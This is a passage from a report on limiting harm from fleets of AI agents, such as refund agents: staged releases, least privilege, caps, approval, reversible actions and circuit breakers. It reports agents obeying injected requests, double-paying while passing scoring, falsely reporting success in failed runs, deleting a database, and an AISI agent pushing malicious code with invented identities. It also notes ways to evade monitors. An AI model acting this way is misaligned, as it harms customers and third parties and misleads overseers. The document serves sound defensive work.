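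Another condition reproduces the timeout in the retry loop. The first attempt at a payment or other change returns an error that doesn't show whether it went through. The agents mishandled this in about half the runs, mostly by trying again without checking, and in 41 percent of the mishandled runs the action took effect twice. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each mishandled it in about 12 percent of runs, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. In one run, Sonnet 5 paid a coworker $200 twice and still passed the task's original scoring, which checked the recipients and the size of each payment but not the number of payments. The retailer's own tests should therefore check the total each order received.

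#### Ten runs out of 122

The second set of measurements comes from an accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running agents on a hacking exercise in a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

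The overall rate was 8 percent, but it varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 produced nine of the ten runs in 43 trials, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced one in 35. The other five models produced none in 44 trials combined. Even if those five are treated as one model, the 3/*n* bound for 44 clean trials is about 7 percent.

The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used them, so ten runs are weaker evidence than ten separate decisions would be.

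#### Why neither rate transfers

Both figures are conditional on situations the testers created. Lia and Dipta put a tempting request into every run of the relevant kind, so the retailer would have to multiply their rate by how often its own customers send one. If one refund message in 1,000 asks for the money to go to someone else and agents obey 43 percent of the time, the fleet makes about 130 such payments an hour. At one message in 100,000, it makes about one. The study doesn't measure that frequency, which affects the number of payments as much as the model's behaviour does.

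The chance of obeying could also differ. Lia and Dipta's instructions forbade the agents to ask anyone for confirmation, so a refund agent that can pass a doubtful case to a clerk might do better, though it might do worse against a customer who keeps refining his wording. The details of the hazard also matter. Models failed 4 percent of the tasks they had previously passed when an attacker's planted instructions arrived by email, and 24 percent when the instructions arrived by text message.

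AISI had deliberately given its agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also made the exercise appear unsolvable by the intended route. AISI writes that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in other settings. An ordinary refund agent has no difficult puzzle to solve, so it has less reason to look for unusual routes, though it might look for them if it can't process an order.

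The design of the 16-model study is more useful to the retailer than its percentages. The retailer can make two copies of each real order, add a misdirected request or a timeout to one copy, and compare the results. It can then check its message history to see how often each condition occurs.

### Releasing in stages

Tests cover cases that somebody chose, so the next step is to let a few agents handle real ones. In a *staged release*, a company gives a new version or permission to a small part of the fleet before the rest. This limits how many agents can fail while the company learns about the change.

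Rare events are unlikely to occur in a small stage, however. Ten refund agents make 3,000 payments in an hour. A trigger that occurs once in 100,000 payments has about a 3 percent chance of appearing in that hour, but the full fleet would encounter it about three times an hour. A stage needs 300,000 payments to have a 95 percent chance of encountering the trigger at least once.

| Agents (illustrative) | Payments an hour | Chance of meeting the trigger in the first hour | Time to make 300,000 payments |
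|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,000 | 3 percent | 100 hours |
| 100 | 30,000 | 26 percent | 10 hours |
| 1,000 | 300,000 | 95 percent | 1 hour |

#### Size

The retailer can set the size of the first stage by dividing the loss it is willing to risk by the most that one agent could lose before someone stops it. An agent that gets every payment wrong for 30 minutes loses $60,000, so a retailer willing to risk $600,000 should start with no more than ten agents. This estimate is pessimistic, but the retailer has no evidence from live work yet to justify assuming a smaller loss per agent.

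This calculation works for payments but not for actions with wide reach. A single agent in the first stage can delete the whole customer database if its login permits it. Limiting the stage to ten agents therefore gives the retailer little protection unless it also gives those agents a login with fewer permissions before the stage begins.

The ten agents should get a random share of customers' requests. If staff send them only the easy orders, the stage won't show how the new version handles harder ones. Comparing them with agents on the old version over the same hours also helps the retailer tell a fault in the new version from a problem at the bank.

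#### Duration

Each stage should last until the agents have made enough payments and handled the ordinary variation in the work. The 100 hours in the table are just over four days, which might not include a weekend, so a full week is better. The retailer should then allow for the delay before harm becomes visible. Duplicate refunds appear in the evening review, but a customer may not notice for weeks that an agent has wrongly closed their account.

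#### What to measure

The agents' own reports are a poor measure of how often they fail. When Lia and Dipta planted all their hazards together, the agents reported success at the end of 88 percent of the runs that failed. The retailer should instead count wrong payments from the bank's records and check a random sample of orders by hand.

It should also count attempts that a constraint blocked, such as a refund above the purchase price that the payment system refused. Blocked attempts are usually more common than completed failures, so they can reveal a problem sooner.

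A third count is how often the agents met each known trigger. Lia and Dipta recorded whether each planted message reached the agent, because an agent that never read a request hasn't resisted it. When they planted all the hazards, the outsider's request reached the agent in 77 percent of runs. If no customer asked for a second refund during the retailer's first stage, the absence of duplicate payments is no evidence that the duplicate check works.

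#### When to expand

The retailer should write down the conditions for expansion before the stage starts, since a manager under pressure will find reasons to excuse a disappointing result. One serious or irreversible harm should be enough to halt the release. After a fix, the stage starts over.

If the first stage makes 300,000 payments without a failure, the 3/*n* bound on the failure rate is 1 in 100,000. A second stage of 100 agents that also makes 300,000 payments should have no more than about three failures on average. Going straight to 1,000 agents would not change the bound per payment, but those three failures could happen within one hour instead of ten, leaving less time to react.

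Some failures are acceptable when the errors are minor, and managers will want to check the results as they come in. But if they check every hour and expand the release as soon as the figures look good, they are more likely to act on figures that look good by chance. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* offers a test, based on the mathematics of betting, that stays valid however often anyone checks.

Suppose the retailer wants to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. It starts with a score of 1, raises the score by 0.005 percent after each correct payment and halves it after each wrong one. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 or higher throughout, the score has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, so the retailer can expand as soon as the score gets there. Reaching 20 takes about 60,000 payments if none fail, and each failure adds about 14,000 more. A fixed-length test would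 need only 30,000 payments without a failure, but a single failure would end it. The scoring method doesn't require the payments to be independent, which is useful in a fleet. It does assume that the failure rate won't jump later because of something that hasn't happened yet.

The retailer must also release every change to the agents in stages, including changes to configuration files, which CrowdStrike had left out of its staged releases.

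### Triggers that no stage meets

The arithmetic for staged releases is based on triggers occurring at random among the payments. But a trigger tied to a date, an outage or an outside change can miss every stage and then affect all the agents at once. Knight Capital, for example, finished its gradual installation before the trigger occurred.

More agents don't help with such triggers, because 1,000 agents running on one day still test only that day's conditions. The 3/*n* bound applies to days as well as payments. After 30 days without a fleet-wide failure, the retailer can conclude only that such failures probably occur on less than a tenth of days, even if the agents made millions of payments in that time. If a trigger occurs only on the first day of the December sale, a release that runs from September to November can't reveal it.

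Some triggers depend on the size of the fleet. A trial with a few Waymo cars, for instance, could not have shown that a power cut would overwhelm the remote workers. An attacker may also wait until the release is complete, when a successful message is worth more to him.

The retailer can create many of these conditions in a test copy of the fleet that uses dummy accounts.

| Trigger | Conditions to simulate |
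|---|---|
| Date | Month-end, 29 February, a clock change, the first day of a sale, the day a credential expires |
| Outage | A payment tool that fails before making a payment or just after it, or becomes very slow; an order history that is missing or out of date |
| Outside change | The supplier's next model version; a new format for the bank's replies; a changed refund law |
| Surge | The busiest day on record at full volume, with every customer asking twice |

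The surge test should run all 1,000 agents, because a smaller number might not overload the services they share. The outage test needs to include both kinds of payment failure, because an agent that always retries will look correct if the payment never went through but will pay twice if it did.

Hazards should be tested in combination as well as separately. Lia and Dipta found that 19 percent of the kinds of failure in runs with all the hazards present had not appeared in the matching runs with a single hazard. The share caused by combining hazards is at most 19 percent, because some of the difference comes from chance variation between runs. Still, a retailer that has tested a sale and a payment outage separately would do well to test a payment outage during a sale.

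The test copy must be unable to act on the outside world, so its agents must not use the live login. But if the copy is too artificial, an agent may recognise the test and behave differently. AISI could not establish how far its agents believed they were in a fictional scenario.

Simulations also include only situations that somebody thought of. An automated search for messages that make the agents fail can widen the range, although Jones and colleagues point out that it may find failures too rare to matter and miss others. The retailer can test for date-related failures more cheaply by keeping a few agents permanently working on dummy orders with their clocks set a week ahead. If they begin to fail, the retailer has up to a week to find out why before the rest of the fleet reaches the same date. The retailer has no such early warning of an unannounced change at the bank or the model's supplier,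 which the agents will first encounter in live work.

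## Restricting authority and preventing irreversible actions

Some triggers will first occur in live work however carefully the retailer tests, so it also has to limit what the agents can do when one occurs. The table lists six kinds of measure the retailer can take, with two versions of the refund cap. The earlier measures work even if nobody notices a problem, while the later ones depend more on a counter or a person. The last column shows how each would change the invented fleet's original loss of $600,000.

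| Measure (illustrative) | Factor it changes | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Remove authority the task does not need | Reach | $600,000 |
| Give each agent its own short-lived credential | Exposure time of a stolen or forgotten credential | $600,000 |
| Separate test from production | Number of agents that can do harm | $600,000 |
| Cap wrong refunds at $2,000 per agent | Number of wrong payments | About $598,000 |
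| Cap wrong refunds at $100,000 for the fleet | Number of wrong payments | $100,000 |
| Require approval for second refunds | Share of payments that go wrong | $60,000 |
| Hold every refund for an hour | Share recovered | None, if the retailer cancels every duplicate in time |

The first three measures don't reduce this loss because the duplicate payments go to real customers, whom the agents must be able to pay. They protect against other gaps, such as a login that lets agents pay strangers or delete the customer database.

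### Removing authority the task does not need

A refund agent normally needs to send money only to the card or account that paid for the order. If the payment system rejects every other destination, no customer message can make an agent pay a stranger. The operator can also limit the agents' access to the customer database to reading the orders they work on.

The main difficulty is finding out what the task requires. Security specialists call the aim *least privilege*, meaning that a person or program has only the access its work needs. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. For instance, a customer's card may have expired since the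 purchase. The retailer can send such cases to a clerk, but if there are many, managers will be tempted to restore the agent's permission.

Providers don't always offer a narrow enough permission either. Railway lets a customer's administrators switch off certain actions for ordinary members, but the two policies Abdelwahab lists cover public web domains and network connections, not deletion.

An agent can also regain authority it has lost. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post on agent identity, warns that even an agent with strictly limited access may exploit a software vulnerability or find a credential that nobody manages any more. The retailer therefore has to remove such credentials from every place the agents can read.

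### Giving each agent its own short-lived credential

When 1,000 agents share a login, the payment records show only that login. With separate credentials, the retailer can see which agent made a payment and cut off that agent while the other 999 keep working. The retailer should still be able to revoke all the credentials at once, as it could with the shared login.

Credentials that expire quickly are dangerous for less time if they are stolen or forgotten. Many tokens are *bearer tokens*, which work for whoever holds them. A token that expires after 15 minutes is useless to someone who finds it in a file a week later, and the token at PocketOS would also have been useless if it had expired. Expiry does not limit what an agent does with a token that is still valid, and the PocketOS deletion took only nine seconds.

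NIST describes two ways to restrict a token further. One ties it to a secret key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. The other, called Rich Authorization Requests, lets a token describe a particular transaction, such as one refund of up to $80 to the card used for a certain order. If a separate service issued only one such token per order, the agents could not refund an order twice even though their instructions lacked the duplicate check. The payment provider would have to support this, and the issuing service would need an accurate record of past refunds.

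If tokens last 15 minutes, the service has to issue 4,000 an hour. If it breaks down, the whole fleet loses access within 15 minutes. It can also keep renewing a misbehaving agent's token until someone stops it. And if each of the 1,000 tokens can still be used to empty the account, the agents have as much authority as before.

Railway now offers AI tools a connection that uses short-lived tokens and stores none on the user's disk. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the AI tool can access. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool on a permitted project, so Abdelwahab goes too far in writing that the connection's fixed set of tools means an agent can't "go rogue".

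### Separating test from production

The 20 test agents in the retailer's inventory use the live login. If someone mistakenly set them to practise on real accounts, every refund they issued would be wrong. If each agent issued five $400 refunds a minute, the retailer would lose $40,000 a minute, twice as much as it loses from the 1,000 live agents in the original example.

The test agents need credentials that the live payment system rejects, because a "test" setting alone doesn't keep them out of it. Abdelwahab points out that a person knows staging and production are different even when the API treats them the same, but an agent may not.

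The retailer then has to maintain a second set of systems with invented customers. These will never match the live ones exactly, so the tests will miss some faults. The separation usually fails through a connection that somebody left in place, such as a token valid on both sides. It can also fail through the route used to put tested changes live. On Railway, administrators can hide a restricted environment's settings from other members, but those members can still deploy new code to it. An agent with a member's access could therefore change a live system without being able to see its settings.

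### Limiting amounts and rates

Suppose the payment system counts second refunds on the same order. Some are legitimate, for example when a customer returns two items a week apart, so the retailer caps their number instead of banning them. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume every second refund here is wrong.

A daily cap of $2,000 per agent limits each agent to five wrong refunds of $400, but it still permits $2 million in wrong refunds across 1,000 agents. In the original half hour, each agent makes 1.5 wrong refunds on average, worth $600. By chance, about four agents would try to make a sixth wrong refund, so the cap would save the retailer roughly $2,000.

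A $100,000 cap on the whole fleet allows 250 wrong refunds. The agents make 50 a minute, so they reach the cap and the loss stops growing after five minutes, 15 minutes before anyone notices the problem. In the formula for the fleet's loss, this cap sets *R*, the largest possible number of wrong payments, to 250.

If the retailer divided the $100,000 equally among the agents, each would have $100, which is too little for a $400 refund. The retailer could instead give $10,000 to each of ten groups of 100 agents. A broken counter would then affect only one group, though a busy group might run out while others had money left.

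What a cap counts matters more than its size. If correct refunds also average $400, the fleet pays out $2 million a minute in ordinary business. A cap of $100,000 on all refunds would stop those refunds within three seconds, and a cap high enough for ordinary business would let a 1 percent error through. A useful cap counts something that is normally rare, such as second refunds or refunds to new accounts, so it will miss a failure that nobody thought to count.

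The possible loss also depends on how often the $100,000 allowance renews. If it renews every hour and nobody investigates for eight hours, the loss can reach $800,000. A cap that stays in force until a person lifts it would limit the loss to $100,000.

The counter also has to reserve money before each payment. Otherwise 1,000 agents might check it at the same moment, each find room for one more refund, and together exceed the cap by up to $400,000.

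The whole fleet shares the service that enforces the cap. If that service fails, the retailer must either stop paying the refunds the cap covers or pay them without a limit, and it should decide which beforehand. Customers can also use up the cap with false claims. After 250 of them, nobody can get a legitimate second refund until a person lifts the cap.

Only someone who can see and block all the actions can enforce a limit on their total. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* argues more generally that the available controls depend on who governs the agents. The retailer governs its whole fleet, so it can enforce such a limit. Railway could have capped the number of databases that agents deleted across all its customers, but no customer could have.

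### Requiring approval for selected actions

A reviewer who needs a minute to compare a refund with the order's payment history can check 60 an hour. The fleet makes 300,000 payments an hour, so checking them all would take 5,000 reviewers. The retailer therefore has to choose which actions a person reviews.

According to CyberScoop, the joint guidance from the five countries' cyber security agencies recommends that humans approve high-impact actions, and that the system's designers, not the agent, decide which actions those are. This is sensible because an agent that misjudges an action may also misjudge whether it needs approval. But a "high-impact" test works poorly for a fleet if it is applied to each action separately. If the retailer required approval only above $500, no $400 duplicate would reach a reviewer, however many there were.

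Suppose instead that a person must approve any second refund. In the original example, 50 requests arrive each minute, which is enough work for 50 reviewers. If they catch 90 percent of the wrong requests, 150 of the 1,500 get through and the loss is $60,000.

In the website outage described earlier, wrong payments rise tenfold, to 500 a minute. The same 50 reviewers can still judge only 50 a minute, so after two hours 54,000 requests are waiting and the newest will wait 18 hours. If the reviewers keep to their usual pace, they wrongly approve 600 requests and the retailer loses $240,000, far less than the $24 million it would lose without them. If their manager tells them to clear the queue, they have six seconds for each request. At that speed they might catch only half the duplicates, and the retailer would lose $12 million.

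The approval system therefore has to keep unanswered requests waiting, and nobody should judge the reviewers by the length of the queue. A surge of similar requests probably has one cause, so someone should look for it before the reviewers decide each request.

Reviewers can also stop paying attention when the volume is normal. NIST calls this *consent fatigue*. When an agent asks for approval too often, people get into the habit of clicking "allow" to keep the work moving. NIST compares this to attacks in which criminals send login prompts to someone's phone until the person approves one. The comparison is plausible, but NIST gives no measured rates of careless approval, and the criminals, unlike the agent, are trying to wear the victim down. The retailer can measure its own rate by adding known duplicates to the queue and counting how many the reviewers approve.

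NIST suggests that people approve a plan in advance instead of approving each step. Railway's own agent similarly collects destructive changes for the user to review before they take effect. Fewer requests with more information in each should help, provided the agent can't depart from the approved plan. For refunds, an approval should specify the order, the amount and the recipient, and the payment system should reject any refund that doesn't match.

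The retailer should also consider whether it needs 50 reviewers before hiring them. A program that can identify second refunds can often also decide whether to approve them, by checking whether the order's total refunds would exceed its price. People are more useful for cases that such a rule can't settle.

### Making the remaining actions reversible

In response to the PocketOS deletion, Railway made volume deletions through its API reversible. A deletion now takes effect only after 48 hours, and the customer can cancel it in the meantime. According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), a runaway script or an overeager agent can therefore no longer delete data with a single request. Railway also delays deleting the backups, which the same command could otherwise still erase.

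At least one other Railway customer needed this before PocketOS did. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a user asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April 2026, 11 days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent. Railway already had the safer mechanism in its dashboard but had left it out of its API.

A delay before a harmful action becomes permanent lets the company reverse more of the harm, but only if someone notices in time. With a 48-hour delay, a deletion at 5 p.m. on a Friday becomes permanent at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before most offices reopen. The delay doesn't prevent the deletion itself, so the service that uses the data may be down until someone restores the data.

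Restoring a deleted volume can go wrong too. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, another thread on the forum, a user describes accidentally deleting a development database. The user reattached the volume to a service, and Railway's software listed it as ready, but it still had a deletion date and the user couldn't open the files. This is one person's report and may reflect a mistake in the procedure, but it is still a good reason to rehearse a recovery before depending on it.

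The retailer could hold refunds in the same way. With a one-hour hold, the money for all 1,500 duplicates would still be in its account when the fleet stopped after 30 minutes, but a ten-minute hold would have kept only the last 500 from going out. Holds make every honest customer wait longer, and even an hour's hold doesn't help if nobody notices the duplicates until the evening. The agents must also be unable to shorten the hold or use another payment route that lacks one.

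Some harms can't be undone, and an agent can't always delay the action that causes them. Once a refund agent has sent a customer's address to a stranger, the retailer can delete the message but can't make the stranger forget the address. An exposed password or card number can be replaced, but a date of birth can't. Holding outgoing messages for an hour could let the retailer stop such a mistake, but a customer in a live chat won't wait that long. A driverless car can't postpone a collision at all while someone reviews its decision. Compensation may help an injured person, but it doesn't reverse the injury.

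### Why detection and reversal cannot replace prevention

Nagaraj and Lee prove a theorem about such harms. They divide a session's financial loss into a recoverable part and a catastrophic part, which comes from irreversible actions such as large transfers to outside accounts. A company has three kinds of control:

- *review*, which detects harmful actions and blocks them
- *reversibility*, which undoes or limits harm
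- *prevention*, which makes a share of the catastrophic actions impossible

The company wants to keep its expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst fraction *α* of sessions, below a limit. If each catastrophic action costs at least *θ* and one occurs in a fraction *p* of sessions, the theorem gives a minimum for the expected shortfall without prevention:

*θ* × min(1, *p* / *α*)

If this minimum exceeds the company's limit, no amount of review or reversibility can meet the limit.

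The proof uses the fact that the recoverable loss can't be negative, so the total loss in any session is at least as large as the catastrophic part. More review and reversibility can shrink the recoverable part towards zero but leave the catastrophic part unchanged. When *p* is smaller than *α*, catastrophic sessions can make up a share *p*/*α* of the worst sessions, and each has a loss of at least *θ*, so the average loss over the worst sessions is at least *θp*/*α*. When *p* is larger, every one of the worst sessions can contain a catastrophe, so the average is at least *θ*.

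In the paper's illustrative example, *θ* is $50,000, *p* is about 0.59 percent and *α* is 1 percent. The minimum is nearly $30,000, while the limit is $2,500. The simulated minimum is higher, at $147,979, because most of the transfers are larger than $50,000. The cheapest combination of controls that meets all of Nagaraj and Lee's limits prevents 99.1 percent of the catastrophic actions, even though a unit of prevention costs four times as much as a unit of review.

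#### The assumption behind the theorem

The result depends mainly on Nagaraj and Lee's stated assumption that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. If a reviewer can refuse a transfer before the money leaves, review reduces *p* and therefore the minimum.

Review does this in the paper's descriptive simulation, which drops the assumption. A reviewer blocks 90 percent of the harmful actions she sees, but when many actions need attention at once, she can't see them all. More review lowers the rate of unblocked catastrophic transfers until it levels off at the 6.6 in 10,000 sessions mentioned earlier, but increasing reversibility doesn't change that rate.

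That rate meets one of the paper's two tests, a tolerance of 1 catastrophe in 1,000 sessions. It fails the other because the remaining transfers, at $50,000 each, add $3,300 to the average loss in the worst 1 percent of sessions, and that amount alone exceeds the $2,500 limit. These transfers get through because the simulated reviewers have limited time and miss some harmful actions. Reviewers who missed far fewer might meet the limit, but that would have to be measured because the theorem can't settle it.

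The theorem therefore holds for any control that acts after the point of no return. Approval before that point is an imperfect form of prevention. A delay like Railway's postpones the point of no return. A deletion that a customer can cancel for 48 hours is reversible during that time, so the theorem doesn't apply until the window closes.

For actions that nobody can reliably check or delay, Nagaraj and Lee recommend requiring a permission that the agent cannot hold, or using a separate process that involves no agent and has its own authorisation. The retailer could let only clerks, using their own logins, send refunds to new accounts. This works only as long as the agents can't perform the action. Crane mistakenly believed that his token could only manage domains, and a company that makes a similar mistake leaves its agents able to perform the action it meant to block.

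### What official guidance covers

Official guidance from 2026 supports most of these measures for individual agents. According to CyberScoop, the agencies' joint guidance from May recommends giving each agent a verified, cryptographically secured identity, using short-lived credentials and encrypting communication. The agencies admit that security practice has not fully caught up with agents. In its summary, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) tells organisations to introduce agents gradually, limit them to low-risk tasks and strictly control their privileges.

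In July the agency went a little further, calling for explicit limits on autonomous planning and execution, and for ways to halt agents, review their actions and, where necessary, reverse them. In August it advised individuals to have a person review and approve agents' actions, which is reasonable for someone with one agent but impractical for every payment made by a large fleet.

In the United States, official work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. Booth and colleagues set out questions for a possible project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), including how to issue and revoke agents' keys, how to delegate a user's authority to an agent, and how to tie an approval to the person who gave it. They propose to build on existing standards, such as OAuth for granting access and SPIFFE for identifying programs. Their paper drew more than 600 formal responses,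 according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page, where "SI" stands for super intelligence, still describes the project as a potential one and invites comments. The project is intended to produce a practice guide, but until one exists, companies deploying agents have to work from general identity standards.

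None of these NIST documents proposes a limit on the combined actions of many agents. Booth and colleagues observe that the scale of agents' actions could grow exponentially, but their questions concern who an agent is and what that agent may do. The measures in CyberScoop's report and the Australian summary also apply to single agents or single actions. The July call for explicit limits could cover a fleet-wide cap, but it doesn't mention one. Without such a cap, a retailer could give all 1,000 agents verified identities, short-lived credentials and only the permissions their work requires, and still lose $600,000 to duplicate refunds in half an hour.

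## Detecting a shared failure and stopping the fleet

Without a fleet-wide cap, the retailer loses $20,000 for every minute its refund agents keep paying duplicates. It can also limit the loss by stopping the agents sooner. The 30 minutes of exposure in the original estimate have four parts, each with its own remedy. The minutes in the table are illustrative.

| Part of exposure time | Minutes | Loss | What ends it in a drill | What shortens it |
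|---|---|---|---|---|
| First harm to first signal | 8 | $160,000 | The first alert or complaint reaches a person | A live count of second refunds across the fleet |
| Signal to recognition that the cause is shared | 12 | $240,000 | Someone writes down that the fault affects more than one agent | Records that show which rules, model and login each agent used |
| Recognition to decision | 4 | $80,000 | Someone with the power to stop the fleet gives the order | A written limit, and a person on duty who needs no further approval |
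| Decision to full stop | 6 | $120,000 | The last wrong payment leaves | A block in the payment system, which doesn't depend on the agents |

In a drill, the retailer runs the full test copy of the fleet on dummy accounts, introduces a fault without warning the staff on duty, and records when each part of the response ends. It should take the final time from the payment records, because an agent listed as stopped on the dashboard may still have payments in progress. The retailer should hold some drills at night or during a sale, and base its plans on the slowest results.

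The second part is the longest here because the first signal is usually a single complaint, which a clerk will naturally treat as one agent's mistake.

According to Nagaraj and Lee, the time to detect a fault plus the time to react must be shorter than the time the system takes to leave its safe limits. If the retailer can accept a loss of $100,000, it has five minutes in the original example and 30 seconds in the website outage, when it loses $200,000 a minute. A response that takes half an hour is too slow in both cases.

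No response is fast enough to stop an action that does irreversible harm immediately, so the retailer has to prevent such actions.

### What monitoring single agents misses

Each refund agent makes a payment every 12 seconds and pays one duplicate every 20 minutes on average. The duplicate goes to a real customer, on a real order, for a normal amount, so someone watching only that agent would see little sign of a problem.

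Some second refunds are also legitimate. Suppose the fleet normally makes ten a minute and the fault raises this to 60. A single agent's expected number over ten minutes rises from 0.1 to 0.6, so most agents still make none or one. Across the fleet, one minute of data is enough to detect the fault, because the normal count rarely exceeds 20.

Like a cap, the total has to count something that is normally rare, because another 50 refunds wouldn't stand out among the fleet's 5,000 payments a minute.

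Repeated patterns can reveal a fault that does not show up in totals. If 40 agents each send one refund to the same new bank account, each payment looks ordinary in its own agent's record, but the account number appears 40 times in the fleet's combined records. The retailer can also search for repeated order numbers and message wordings.

If agents across the fleet start refusing fewer requests within the same ten minutes, something they all depend on has probably changed. The retailer can then group the agents by instruction file, model version and login to find what the failing agents share. If the 80 agents on the old holiday rules made all the duplicate payments, those rules are probably the cause.

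Adding monitors helps only if they can observe different things. Nagaraj and Lee show that when monitors share a blind spot, several are no better than one at detecting a fault within it. Ten programs that read the agents' own log will all miss a payment that the log omits. Monitors that take readings at intervals can also miss a burst of harm that begins and ends between readings, and an attacker who knows the schedule can time the burst to fall in that gap.

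Nagaraj and Lee's monitors track what an agent attempts, because a control that limits harm also hides evidence of the fault. For example, once the retailer blocks second refunds, completed duplicate refunds fall to zero even if no one has fixed the agents. The number of attempted duplicates shows whether the fault remains.

### A circuit breaker for the refund fleet

A *circuit breaker* is an automatic rule that halts activity when a measured quantity passes a limit. The retailer could halt refunds when the number of second refunds within 30 seconds reaches 30, which is 25 more than the usual five. Those 25 excess refunds cost $10,000 in both examples, but they take 30 seconds to accumulate in the original example and three seconds in the website outage.

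These figures hold only if payments stop as soon as the breaker trips. If a person then needed six minutes to shut down the agents, the retailer would lose another $120,000 in the first case and $1.2 million in the second.

A lower limit triggers sooner but causes more false alarms. The estimates below assume that legitimate second refunds arrive independently at a steady ten a minute.

| Second refunds within 30 seconds that trip the breaker | Loss before it trips | False alarms |
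|---|---|---|
| 15 | $4,000 | Several a day |
| 20 | $6,000 | A few a year |
| 30 | $10,000 | Practically none |

Waiting for a few more refunds therefore removes nearly all the false alarms. Nagaraj and Lee similarly find that, for monitors in general, the detection delay grows only with the logarithm of how rare false alarms must be. For example, cutting the permitted rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 only doubles the delay.

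But the rate of legitimate second refunds varies. If it triples after a holiday, even the limit of 30 will cause several false alarms a day, so the retailer should set the limit relative to what is normal for that day and hour.

A slow fault needs a separate count. If only 0.1 percent of payments go wrong, the fleet makes 5 extra second refunds a minute. None of these limits could reliably catch so small an increase without many false alarms, yet the loss would reach $2.88 million in a day. A breaker that trips when second refunds reach 750 within an hour, up from the usual 600, would catch this fault after about 30 minutes and a loss of $60,000.

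All these breakers work only if the harmful refunds are of a type that is normally rare. If a program can identify exactly which refunds are harmful, it should simply reject them. A breaker is useful when each refund could be legitimate but their number is suspicious.

### Trading halts in March 2020

US stock markets have had circuit breakers since 1988. The current rule compares the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, with its previous closing value. A fall of 7 percent halts trading across the market for 15 minutes, a fall of 13 percent halts it again, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. The first two halts don't apply from 3:25 p.m. on.

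As the pandemic spread in March 2020, the 7 percent rule halted trading four times in ten days. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts had worked as intended. More than 9,000 securities stopped trading promptly, and soon after they reopened, prices were about as stable as on other days in that turbulent period. The group consisted of the exchanges and FINRA, which oversees US brokers, with trading firms as advisers, so it was partly judging its own work. It also couldn't observe what would have happened without the halts.

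*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compares stock trading around the same halts. Prices became more volatile immediately after trading resumed, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume rose, especially purchases of stocks that had fallen sharply. The study concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market, which is compatible with the Working Group's findings if the disruption was brief.

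The prospect of a halt can also make a fall worse. Traders who expect one may sell early for fear of being unable to sell later, which pushes prices towards the limit that triggers the halt. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes a model by the MIT finance professor Chen and his co-authors that predicts it. In their data on stock-index futures from 2013 to 2020, volatility rose faster and faster as the market approached a limit.

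Other evidence is mixed. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that the March 2020 price falls appeared to accelerate near the limit, but bad news could also explain the acceleration. WFE, the exchanges' trade association, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, the opposite of what a magnet effect would produce.

The choice of limit matters. China introduced a circuit breaker with a 5 percent limit in January 2016. It tripped on two of its first four days, and the authorities soon abolished it. Chen argues that volatile markets need wider limits and that regulators should look for direct evidence of disorderly trading as well as falling prices. He saw no obvious signs of a malfunctioning market before the March 2020 halts, and thinks it would probably have kept working without them.

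The prospect of a halt doesn't make refund agents hurry, but customers might rush to claim refunds if they heard that one was coming. An attacker who knew the limit that triggers a halt could also stay just below it. The retailer therefore has good reason to keep its limit secret.

Even an automatic halt can include a manual step. In 2020 the futures exchange CME waited for notice on a conference call and then halted trading by hand, about a minute after each breach. Traders traded roughly 4,400 contracts in those intervals, and CME let the trades stand. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that arrived after the halts had begun. A refund sent after the stop order may be harder to cancel than a trade, so the retailer should count such refunds in its drills.

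### Limits before the trade

Trading halts begin after prices have moved, but US brokers must also block certain orders before they reach an exchange. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) requires their systems to reject any order that would take a customer or the broker over a preset total credit or capital limit. The systems must also reject orders whose price or size appears to be a mistake, individually or over a short period. They must reject orders that look like duplicates too, a check the refund fleet lacks.

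The SEC illustrated the need for such limits with the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The new rule also ended some brokers' practice of letting customers trade under the broker's identity without any checks. One estimate had put such trading at 38 percent of average daily US stock trading.

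The checks slow orders down and cost money. One commenter told the SEC that the delay would make some small trading firms' business unworkable. The SEC conceded that the rule might reduce competition among brokers, but decided that protecting the market justified these drawbacks. Brokers must control their own financial limits, review the whole system at least once a year and have their chief executive certify it.

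A legal duty doesn't guarantee a working limit. The rule already applied when Knight failed in 2012, but the firm had a limit that wasn't connected to its order router. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists other weaknesses the regulator has found, such as unreasonable daily totals and price checks that leave out certain order types.

FINRA's *Market Access Controls* recommends adding up exposure across accounts and systems before a trade, and having clear procedures for temporary and permanent changes to a limit. The retailer needs the same procedures, because otherwise a manager may raise the refund limit for a busy afternoon and forget to lower it.

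### What stopping costs

A false alarm that halts all refunds for 15 minutes delays 75,000 of them. If false alarms are frequent, staff also learn to ignore the breaker or switch it off.

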